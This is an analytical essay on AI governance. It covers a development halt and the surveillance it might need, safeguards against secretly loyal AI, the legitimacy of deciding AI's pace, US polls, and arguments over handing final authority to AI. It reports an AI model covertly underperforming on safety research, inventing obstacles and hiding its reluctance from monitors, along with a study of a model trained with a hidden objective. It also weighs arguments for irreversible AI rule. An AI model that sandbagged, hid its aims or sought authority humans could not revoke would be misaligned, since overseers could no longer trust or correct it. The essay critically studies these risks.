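Some opponents of a halt argue that it would create the tyranny that others fear from AI itself. Someone would have to find and stop every forbidden project, they say, and anyone with the power to do that could use it for much else. Bostrom set out the general dilemma in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

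Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals and small groups, no authority can solve global problems against the will of states, and people have widely varied motives, including a few who would welcome mass destruction. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. To survive that discovery, a government would have to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom imagines people wearing cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor. He doesn't recommend this, and he warns that such powers could support a lasting totalitarian regime.

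Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is meant to prevent the disaster that superintelligence would bring if it is a black ball, without giving a state the frightening powers that this seems to require. Inspectors would track clusters of chips, so they could leave ordinary homes alone. The treaty needs no world government, and the United States and China would each hold a veto, so neither could run the system alone.

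This is a good reply for a halt of a few years, but it weakens as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues estimate, a training run that takes 5,000 chips today would take 16 in a little over five years and a single chip in under eight. Gains may not continue at that rate down to such small machines, but if they did, inspectors would eventually have to search homes. A ban on research could delay this. If it cut the yearly gain to 30%, it would be about 22 years before the run fit on 16 chips and about 32 before it fit on one.

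But the ban itself requires governments to watch the specialists who could do the forbidden research. This is much narrower than watching everyone, and governments already vet people who work with nuclear secrets. It still seriously restricts scientists, and officials could use "dangerous research" as a pretext for acting against critics. AI would make abuse easier because it could analyse the specialists' messages and movements automatically, as Amodei warned it could do for the whole population.

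If a government were allowed to exceed the draft's limits for security work while everyone else had to stop, it would gain the sole access that makes a coup easier. A halt without exemptions would deny new capabilities to the enforcers too. The safest version would therefore apply to military laboratories as well as companies, let rival states inspect every authorised run, and require legislatures to renew the powers over researchers every few years.

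A race poses the same dilemma. The winner might have a decisive lead and no foreign inspectors, and a government afraid of losing would have its own reasons for secrecy and surveillance. If superintelligence later became cheap enough to build at home, a state that had never agreed to a halt would still have to choose between policing everyone and accepting the danger. The objection about tyranny is therefore a reason to limit a halt's duration and powers, and to use the time to find defences that don't rely on constant surveillance. The objection is strongest against a permanent halt.

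### Safeguards against concentration

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How it can fail | What risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several frontier projects | Sole access to the best models | One project pulls far ahead, or the leaders collude | Racing, and more sites for thieves to attack |
| Access for every branch of government | An executive that outmatches courts and legislators | Every branch uses the same disloyal model | More people who could leak or misuse it |
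| Published rules for model behaviour | Openly loyal AI | Developers keep a secret version with other rules | Refusal of legitimate orders |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Secretly loyal AI | Auditors miss a well-hidden signal | An advantage for anyone who escapes the audit |
| Open models | Sole access to capable models | The best models stay private | Misuse by anyone who removes the safeguards |

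No safeguard in the table protects against both openly and secretly loyal AI. Published rules could require a model to refuse anyone who tries to seize power, including its own developer, but outsiders would need an audit to know whether the model had been successfully trained to follow them. Auditors could find a secret loyalty to a company's chief executive, but an audit would not help against a president who openly ordered the army to use AI that obeyed only him.

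Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a similar document for its models. For military systems, the more important question is whether the AI obeys the law or a particular person. In the Washington ruling, the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Officials planning a coup would see a model that refused to help them as one of these, and a supplier that built in such a refusal might receive the same label as Anthropic. Congress could prevent this by requiring the Pentagon to buy systems that refuse clearly illegal orders, which would make the refusal part of the contract.

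Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, so auditors who can only chat with a model may miss a great deal. The hidden aim was also much simpler than a plan to seize power. Hadshar warns that measures aimed at one kind of power grab could shift the danger to another actor. For example, if audits applied to companies but exempted military projects, they would mainly help a head of state.

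She puts more trust in measures that help people understand what is going on, such as giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to frontier AI, and giving the public AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts. A parliamentary committee with its own models and technical staff could examine thousands of government contracts for signs that one person was gaining control. It should use models from more than one supplier, since a disloyal model could leave out the contracts that showed those signs.

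Having several AI projects or releasing models openly makes it less likely that one group will have capabilities nobody else can match, but it also gives more people access to those capabilities. If each project had a 2% chance each year of a thief or rogue employee using its best model for mass harm, and these chances were independent, the yearly risk of at least one such incident would be 2% with one project, almost 10% with five and about 33% with twenty. Open release spreads access even more widely, because anyone can copy the model and it can't be recalled.

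Whether spreading a capability makes people safer depends on whether one holder can still do harm when others have it too. A coup requires an advantage over everyone else, so additional holders make it harder. But a single person with an engineered virus can kill millions, and others with the same knowledge may be unable to stop it. Governments should therefore spread tools for analysing information and overseeing officials widely, and restrict those for designing pathogens. Hacking is a harder case because defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws, while attackers can use the same model to find and exploit them. Giving defenders access some months before a general release would help, as long as the defenders include courts, legislatures and the opposition's election staff as well as the executive.

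More projects also make it harder to develop AI slowly. A single project can stop whenever its managers choose, but five competitors would all have to keep an agreement to stop. Plan A's common ceiling would give competing projects little reason to hurry, but only if governments can verify it. If they can't, they have to choose between more projects, which would race faster, and fewer projects, which would concentrate power more.

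A country can get some protection without a treaty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty built into one company's systems could not reach most of the country's weapons. The Pentagon could adopt this rule while people still do nearly all of the relevant work. Adopting it would be much harder after one supplier's systems had replaced those people, because the government would then depend on the company it wanted to restrain.

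## Who has the right to decide how fast AI develops

A frontier AI company in the United States can start a larger training run without asking anyone's permission. It therefore has the power to decide, but not necessarily the right. A parliament may have the right to stop the run but no way of learning about it. Legitimacy concerns only the right to decide, and philosophers have based it mainly on whether an authority guides people well, gives them an equal say, or has their consent.

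### Three grounds of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person or body has authority over you if you act better on the reasons you already have by following its directives than by judging for yourself. Pilots, for example, already have reason to avoid collisions, and they avoid more of them by obeying an air traffic controller, who can see all the planes. This kind of authority can vary from person to person, so a safety rule about chemicals may bind a householder but not a chemist who knows more than the people who wrote it. Raz excludes matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. His test doesn't require an authority to be elected, or even human, so in principle an AI system could pass it.

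On the democratic view, a decision has authority when the people it binds have an equal say in making it. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. Someone who ignores a fair vote because they are sure it was wrong puts their own judgement above everyone else's. A company that launches a risky model doesn't legally bind the public, because it gives them no orders. But many democratic theorists extend the equal say to everyone a decision seriously affects, which for superintelligence means everyone alive.

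John Locke argued in 1689 that nobody comes under another's political power without consent. Few people have ever expressly agreed to be governed, so Locke counted living in a country as tacit consent. David Hume replied in 1748 that, by this reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume's objection is even stronger for superintelligence, because moving to another country would not put anyone out of its reach.

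| | Good guidance (Raz) | Equal say | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds a risky model | Doubtful, because it knows the model best but profits from launching it | No | From customers, but not from bystanders |
| An elected government forbids the model | Yes, if it judges the risk better or ends a race that developers don't want | Yes, within its territory | Only if living there counts |
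| Two powerful states bind the rest of the world | Possibly, if their limits prevent a catastrophe | No | Only from states that agree |

On every view, an AI company has a weak claim to decide how fast AI develops. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. A company could answer that it commands nobody and so needs no authority, but it would then have to justify imposing the risk.

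### Where the three views disagree

Christiano's and Raz's views conflict when a government is elected but mistaken, or unelected but wise. Suppose a legislature votes to lift a halt that every competent safety reviewer considers essential. On Christiano's view the vote still has authority, while on Raz's it has none over people who would act worse by following it. If an unelected regulator with excellent judgement instead kept the halt in force against the public's wishes, the regulator would have authority on Raz's view but not on Christiano's.

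On Raz's view, even a developer who understands the risk better than the regulator may do better by obeying a common rule. The developer's reasons include avoiding a race, and a single exception to the rule could restart one.

People disagree most about two states binding the rest of the world. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that countries in a treaty use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter anyone outside it from building superintelligence. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that threatens humanity with extinction. This is close to Raz's argument because it appeals to reasons outsiders already have. It is convincing about avoiding extinction but less convincing about any particular limit, since poorer countries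 may have more reason to take risks.

An arrangement between the United States and China fails on the democratic view, because about four-fifths of humanity lives outside the two countries and China's citizens can't vote their government out. Whether other governments have consented depends on the legal route. A treaty can't bind a state that hasn't agreed to it, but members of the United Nations have promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council used this power to make every state pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. The United States and China could seek a similar resolution on AI, although they would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Every member government would have consented in advance by joining the UN, but most people would still have no say.

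Stopping someone doesn't always require authority over them. If a neighbour is about to burn down the street, you may take away his matches without gaining the right to run his household. By the same reasoning, two states could stop a foreign project that was about to build superintelligence. But self-defence wouldn't justify everything in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Many existing models exceed its training limit and haven't caused a catastrophe. The limit is that low as a precaution against what better algorithms might make possible, and imposing that precaution on other countries does require authority.

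### Whether knowing more gives a right to rule

Epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, has had defenders since Plato. Jason Brennan, a recent one, argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. By that standard, AI researchers might seem the obvious people to decide how fast AI develops.

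In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund agrees that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that knowing better gives anyone a right to rule. He calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what you should eat, but can't order you to eat it. For Estlund, authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even a group with excellent training may share biases whose harm outweighs the benefit of its knowledge.

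AI researchers know more than legislators about how models fail, but they disagree widely about the danger, and many of them own shares in companies that profit from developing AI quickly. A researcher may be able to estimate that a model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, but that doesn't make the researcher an authority on whether humanity should accept that risk.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter to the US government, avoid Estlund's fallacy because they use their expertise only as a reason to be heard. Sam Altman came closer to it when he said that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may be right that the benefits justify the bad outcomes, but that would not entitle him to decide for everyone.

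Estlund's objection does not justify ignoring experts. In his theory, democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, so a legislature that refused to look at technical evidence would weaken its claim to authority.

### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want ordinary people to decide how fast AI develops. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

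Landemore and Tang compare two linked races, one among companies and one between Washington and Beijing, to a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat for days. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, but then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. Landemore and Tang conclude that the racers need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Outside evaluators can do some of the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who work at a company's invitation and apply that company's risk thresholds.

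In an earlier essay for Fortune (2023), written with Andrew Sorota, Landemore and Tang proposed choosing assembly members at random and imagined a global assembly working alongside local ones. A random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include about 40 Americans, 170 Chinese and 180 Indians. A smaller sample is more likely to misrepresent the world by chance. If 55% of humanity wanted a slowdown, a random assembly of 100 would start with fewer than half its members in favour about 13% of the time, and one of 1,000 less than 0.1% of the time. These figures assume that everyone invited accepts, which is unlikely.

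Setting the pace of AI development requires both value judgements and technical ones. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are very good at judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, which doesn't usually require diagnosing a technical incident. The attack on Hugging Face was over long before an assembly could have met. A workable assembly would therefore set the acceptable level of risk and leave inspectors to apply it.

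**Independence** is the hardest requirement to meet. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before the joint proposal, sets out a three-stage process. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people. Participants would then debate one another online, and finally local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, with the UN as its natural convener. The first stage is fast, but it relies on the companies whose pace is in question. Landemore acknowledges that their models' values are often more extreme than the average person's, and that an unrepresentative consultation would have limited legitimacy. The UN belongs to governments, and an assembly member from an authoritarian country might be afraid to disagree with their own government. Secret ballots would help with the voting but not with the debate.

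The most obvious objection is that such an assembly could not enforce anything. Landemore answers in the August essay that a global constitution for AI would bind states as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court can enforce the Declaration, but governments invoke it and damage their reputations by ignoring it. States that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. National assemblies without powers of enforcement have had mixed results, which in Ireland and France depended on elected politicians. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, and parliament put the question to a referendum, which passed in 2018. France's climate convention made 149 proposals, many of which the government weakened or dropped.

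In a stag hunt, a trusted assembly could still make a large difference. Suppose one of five frontier developers thinks each of the others has an independent 90% chance of slowing down. The chance that all four do is then 66%. If a failed slowdown is worth nothing, joining makes sense only if a successful one is worth at least 1.5 times as much as racing. If the assembly raised each developer's chance of slowing down to 99%, success would have to be worth only 4% more than racing.

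But this works only if the race is a stag hunt. If a country expects to gain more by racing while its rivals hold back than by slowing down with them, it will race even against rivals it trusts completely. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A leader who believes that would have to be persuaded that winning is dangerous, and an assembly's promise that others will hold back doesn't do that.

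The assembly would have a better democratic claim than two governments acting alone, because everyone would have the same chance of selection, though not an equal say. Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens outside an assembly would have to defer blindly to members they did not choose and cannot remove. Landemore's plan to add referendums where possible would partly meet this objection.

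### Polls on slowing or banning AI

Opinion polls are a cheaper way to find out what people want, but they don't give anyone authority. Hendrix collected five American polls from 2026 on the pace of AI.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
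| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% move faster |
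| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

CBS News and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, and support for stopping or slowing AI development was 55% in the CBS poll and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. The gap is far larger than the margins of error, and wording probably explains much of it. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and gave a reason for stopping. In both polls, more people wanted to slow down than to stop. None of the five questions mentioned China or the downsides of delay.

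Many Republicans and Democrats are concerned about the pace of AI. In three of the four polls with party figures, most Republicans said AI was moving too fast. In the CBS poll, 41% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats wanted companies to stop or slow down. Eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI.

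People favour stricter limits when surveys ask about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, in which 64% said "superhuman" AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it is proven safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% said only once AI companies could show that it was safe and controllable. The institute also organised the petition for a ban, so it had an interest in the result.

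The Future of Life Institute's survey (2025) also suggests that many people don't have a settled policy in mind. In the full analysis, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so at least a third must have supported both. When the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between competing approaches, a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no regulation (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026).

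These polls are good evidence that most Americans want more caution, but much weaker evidence that most want a halt. Americans are also only about 4% of the people whom superintelligence would affect.

### The November midterms

The clearest votes on AI were about data centres. On 3 November, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures on them, and voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community. But voters' worries included water, electricity, land and noise, and someone can oppose a data centre nearby while wanting AI to advance faster.

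Some of the measures wouldn't restrict frontier training much even where they apply. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A centre just below that limit could run about 23,000 H100s, enough to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours at full speed. But together, local votes could slow the industry. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

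The national result is harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters fits Hashim's view better. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026). Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the CBS exit polls, but not the most important one. A vote for a candidate also combines many issues, so it can't show whether the voter wanted a slowdown, a halt or only lower electricity bills.

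Congress has the right to act on AI even without a mandate on the issue. Elected legislators regularly decide questions that hardly came up in the campaign, and on the democratic view their laws still bind developers in the United States. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though the bill would still need the president's signature. People in other countries had no vote in November, yet they would share the danger if Congress let development continue and lose some of the benefits if it didn't.

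## Handing final authority to AI: the case for and against

Congress can pass a law on AI in one session and repeal it in the next. Handover would remove that option for whatever decisions it covered, because no human institution could take the authority back. From day to day, handover can look the same as delegation, since a machine makes the decisions in both cases. But under delegation, a legislature could still reverse the arrangement the next year, even against the AI's advice.

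The time limit excludes cases where lawmakers have the legal power to take the work back but would need decades to rebuild the ability to do it. The words "against the AI's advice" matter because a legislature that changes course only when the AI agrees has given the AI a veto. Lawmakers need information that the AI doesn't control, as well as the legal power and staff to take the work back, because otherwise they would have no basis for disagreeing with the AI.

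| Arrangement | Could a legislature reverse it next year? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI drives most cars | Yes, if people can still drive or travel another way | Delegation |
| AI approves benefit claims, and caseworkers hear appeals | Yes | Delegation |
| AI approves benefit claims, and nobody else knows how | In law, but not in practice | Handover by neglect |
| AI has the final say over launching nuclear weapons | No | Handover of one decision |
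| AI governs, and can block any change to its powers | No | Full handover |

Constitutions complicate the test because they also stop legislatures from changing some things quickly. But people can amend a constitution, even if it takes years. A constitutional clause that gave authority to an AI would amount to handover only if the AI could block people from amending it.

### The argument that governing is a service

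Scott Alexander defended handover in October 2026, in an essay called *Against Against Handover*. His argument treats the state as a service provider, and its steps are short:

1. The state exists to provide services.
2. People may automate a service once machines do it better.
3. Governing is such a service.
4. People may therefore automate governing once machines do it better.

This conclusion permits handover but doesn't require it. A second argument, about saving lives, goes further. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that its supporters think it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to withhold control from an AI that had proved better than every human at curing diseases or averting disasters. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that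 the cars are safer than human drivers.

Writers have considered handing very different amounts of authority to AI. Plan A, which Alexander helped write, would give AI systems final authority over only a few matters. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" to delay superintelligence until people understood it better. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using criteria derived from human values.

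Alexander has also considered giving AI authority over everything. He wrote that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply tell it, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit". Zhou (2026) quotes the line in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* as an example of a future he finds repellent. Alexander's advice assumes a perfect ruler and leaves open whether anyone could build one. Giving AI narrower authority requires less trust. A system that could only veto a nuclear launch might fail badly in a war, but it couldn't raise taxes or close a newspaper.

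### Whether governing is only a service

A plumber provides a service, but the householder decides where the sink goes and can hire someone else. Voters are in the householder's position when they choose between a railway and a hospital. Engineers, human or artificial, can say what each would cost and how many people would use it, but the choice also depends on what the country wants. Unlike a plumber, the state then forces people who disagree with the choice to pay for it. So the third step of Alexander's argument is true of much that governments do, such as processing passports, but doubtful for the choice of goals.

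Defenders of handing final authority to AI can reply that most people have little self-rule to lose. One vote among 100 million almost never changes a national result, and officials make most decisions. An AI that asked every citizen what they wanted and took the answers seriously might follow their wishes more closely than a parliament does. In China, where people can't vote their government out, a benevolent AI would take away even less self-rule.

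This is a good reply to anyone who values democracy only because it gets people what they want. But voters together also have the power to dismiss their rulers, even if no single vote matters. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. People ruled by an AI they could not dismiss would be unfree in the same way, even if it granted their every wish. Citizens of a dictatorship already have such a master, which is a reason for them to want a government they can dismiss, but replacing the dictator with an AI would not give them one.

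In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill described a similar ruler, a good despot with superhuman mental energy who manages all the affairs of a passive people. He feared that people who never had to decide anything together would lose both the ability and the wish to do so. He could be wrong, because people might get plenty of practice from running clubs, firms and towns if the AI left those alone, and voting every few years doesn't give them much practice anyway. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, complains that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for self-determination, so it matters how much an AI ruler would leave for people to decide.

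An AI could meet Raz's standard of good guidance on technical matters, though not where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. A referendum in which everyone had an equal say could also give the AI the consent of those who voted for it. But people born later would live under the same AI with no chance to withdraw that consent. A delegation that voters renew every few years avoids this problem.

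### What it is worth to keep a way back

Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year in some country and AI drivers would kill only 8,000. Using AI drivers would then save 32,000 lives a year, which is a very strong reason to allow them. But the country can save all of those lives by delegating the driving to AI while keeping the power to ban it.

The argument about lives therefore supports handover only if the power to reverse a decision itself costs lives, as it will when people use it by mistake. If there is a 5% chance each year that a shocking crash leads the legislature to ban AI drivers for a year, the expected loss is 5% of 32,000, or 1,600 lives a year. Handover saves more lives than delegation only if

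(chance of a mistaken reversal × lives it would cost) > (chance of a serious AI failure × lives a reversal would save).

For a superintelligent ruler, both sides of this comparison are much larger. If the ruler could prevent all of the world's 60 million deaths a year, and people again had a 5% chance each year of wrongly suspending it for a year, handover would save 3 million lives a year in expectation. But a failure that a timely reversal would have prevented might kill all 8 billion people. If the yearly chance of such a failure is above 3 million divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 2,700, handover loses more lives than it saves.

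Supporters of handover can dispute the numbers, since the limit would rise to about 1 in 270 if voters were fickle enough to suspend a good ruler every other year. They can also argue that the power to reverse the handover might not protect anyone from this particular failure, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would be unlikely to let a parliament switch it off. But that is a much better argument against building such a system at all.

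Some failures would also be slow. An AI might govern well for 50 years while following a slightly wrong theory of what makes a life go well, and its mistakes would grow as it reshaped schools, medicine and families. A benevolent AI would notice and correct many of its own errors, but it would be least likely to notice an error in the standard it used to identify them. A legislature with the power to intervene could ask people how they liked their lives and change the standard.

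### Whether anyone could prove that an AI is benevolent

A clean record is weak evidence that an AI ruler will stay safe. As a rule of thumb, if a system gets through *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 2,700, testers would need about 8,100 years of trials without one. They could run thousands of copies in simulated worlds at once to reach that total. The main obstacle is that the trials would have to resemble the real situation, in which nobody could take the power back, but somebody always can during a test. A system that recognised this difference might behave well until the test was over.

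Researchers might do better by examining how a model works inside, but they are far from being able to certify that a model is fit to rule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Giving a model irrevocable power requires much more certainty than deciding how fast to train the next one.

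In November 2026, OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research, a new reason to doubt that AI should be given final authority (Mowshowitz, *AI #194*, 2026). In OpenAI's account, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without admitting it. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capability research.

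The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks were troubling, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. Astra instead hid its reluctance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The doubts might encourage someone who wants an AI ruler with a conscience, but if a ruler behaved like Astra, a parliament that asked it for a policy the ruler disliked might get a poor one with convincing excuses.

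OpenAI could detect the gap because it could give the same model the same work under two descriptions. Reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 16% takes about 500 independent items of each kind. A government can't repeat its work hundreds of times under each description, so it would see only that a programme had gone badly, which happens often.

Supporters of handover can point out that Astra is not a superintelligence, that OpenAI caught the problem, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Two models are also too few to establish a trend. However, the gap appeared in the newer model and grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so nobody can yet promise that the next model will be free of it.

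### The dispute of November 2026

The public argument about handover grew out of a lecture that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave at Harvard on 22 October. Ball said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He called this the "silent consensus" and said it rests on a feeling of inevitability rather than agreement that the outcome is good. "I despise the silent consensus," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In November he published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own.

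Ball's main evidence against inevitability was the labour market. He argued that people who believed in inevitability five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to have caused far more unemployment. This is a fair point about speed, but people could still lose control gradually. Ball admitted that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, many basic tenets of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

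Teslo heard the same resignation in San Francisco from an employee of a large AI company. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea.

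On 25 November Mills reported in Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also described an old company slide, which Zhou dates to 2023, that presented Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

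Leaders of rival companies had already spoken in favor of human control without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang of Meta. Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Elon Musk was less hopeful and repeated his old view that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence.

Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro). He opposes giving AI the job of governing, but thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases of driving, drug design and programming (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). He also said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on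 its own. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Mills had collected several of these remarks, which the reversal test helps sort.

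| What Amodei had said | Handover or delegation? |
|---|---|
| In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people will want to turn decisions over to AI (February 2026) | Delegation, if lawmakers can take the decisions back, which he didn't specify |
| Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first (February 2026) | Delegation, as long as a government can withdraw the weapons |
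| AI systems could lead research projects and give orders to humans (November 2024) | Neither, because managing a laboratory is not public authority |
| AI systems might distribute economic resources (2024) | Handover, if nobody could change how they did it |
| There will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they decide worse | A reason to reject handover |

None of these remarks clearly calls for handover, and the last one contradicts the argument about lives. Williams still doubts the denial, because he thinks Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for handover and because other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and doubts that the slide ever had full corporate approval. The public record supports Mowshowitz about Amodei himself, but it offers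 little evidence about his employees' views. Axios reported those views without naming the employees, and Amodei can't settle what they believe by stating his own position.

Everyone in the dispute also had an interest in how it looked. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, and Mills reports that some AI leaders fear talk of giving up control will feed a public backlash. The slogans on all sides left out who could reverse an AI's decision and how, which is what a voter would most need to know.

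A company could also drift towards handover while its leaders sincerely opposed it. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September and is speeding up work on the next model. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, has warned about handing over AI development inside the companies. According to Mowshowitz, it wants governments to require companies to report how much of this work they have automated. Such reports would be better evidence of a drift towards handover than anyone's statement of principle.

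### Whether only a halt avoids handover

Mowshowitz dislikes handover but thinks its opponents have no workable alternative. He argues that every other approach he has seen, except not building superintelligence, either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He challenges others to propose a better plan.

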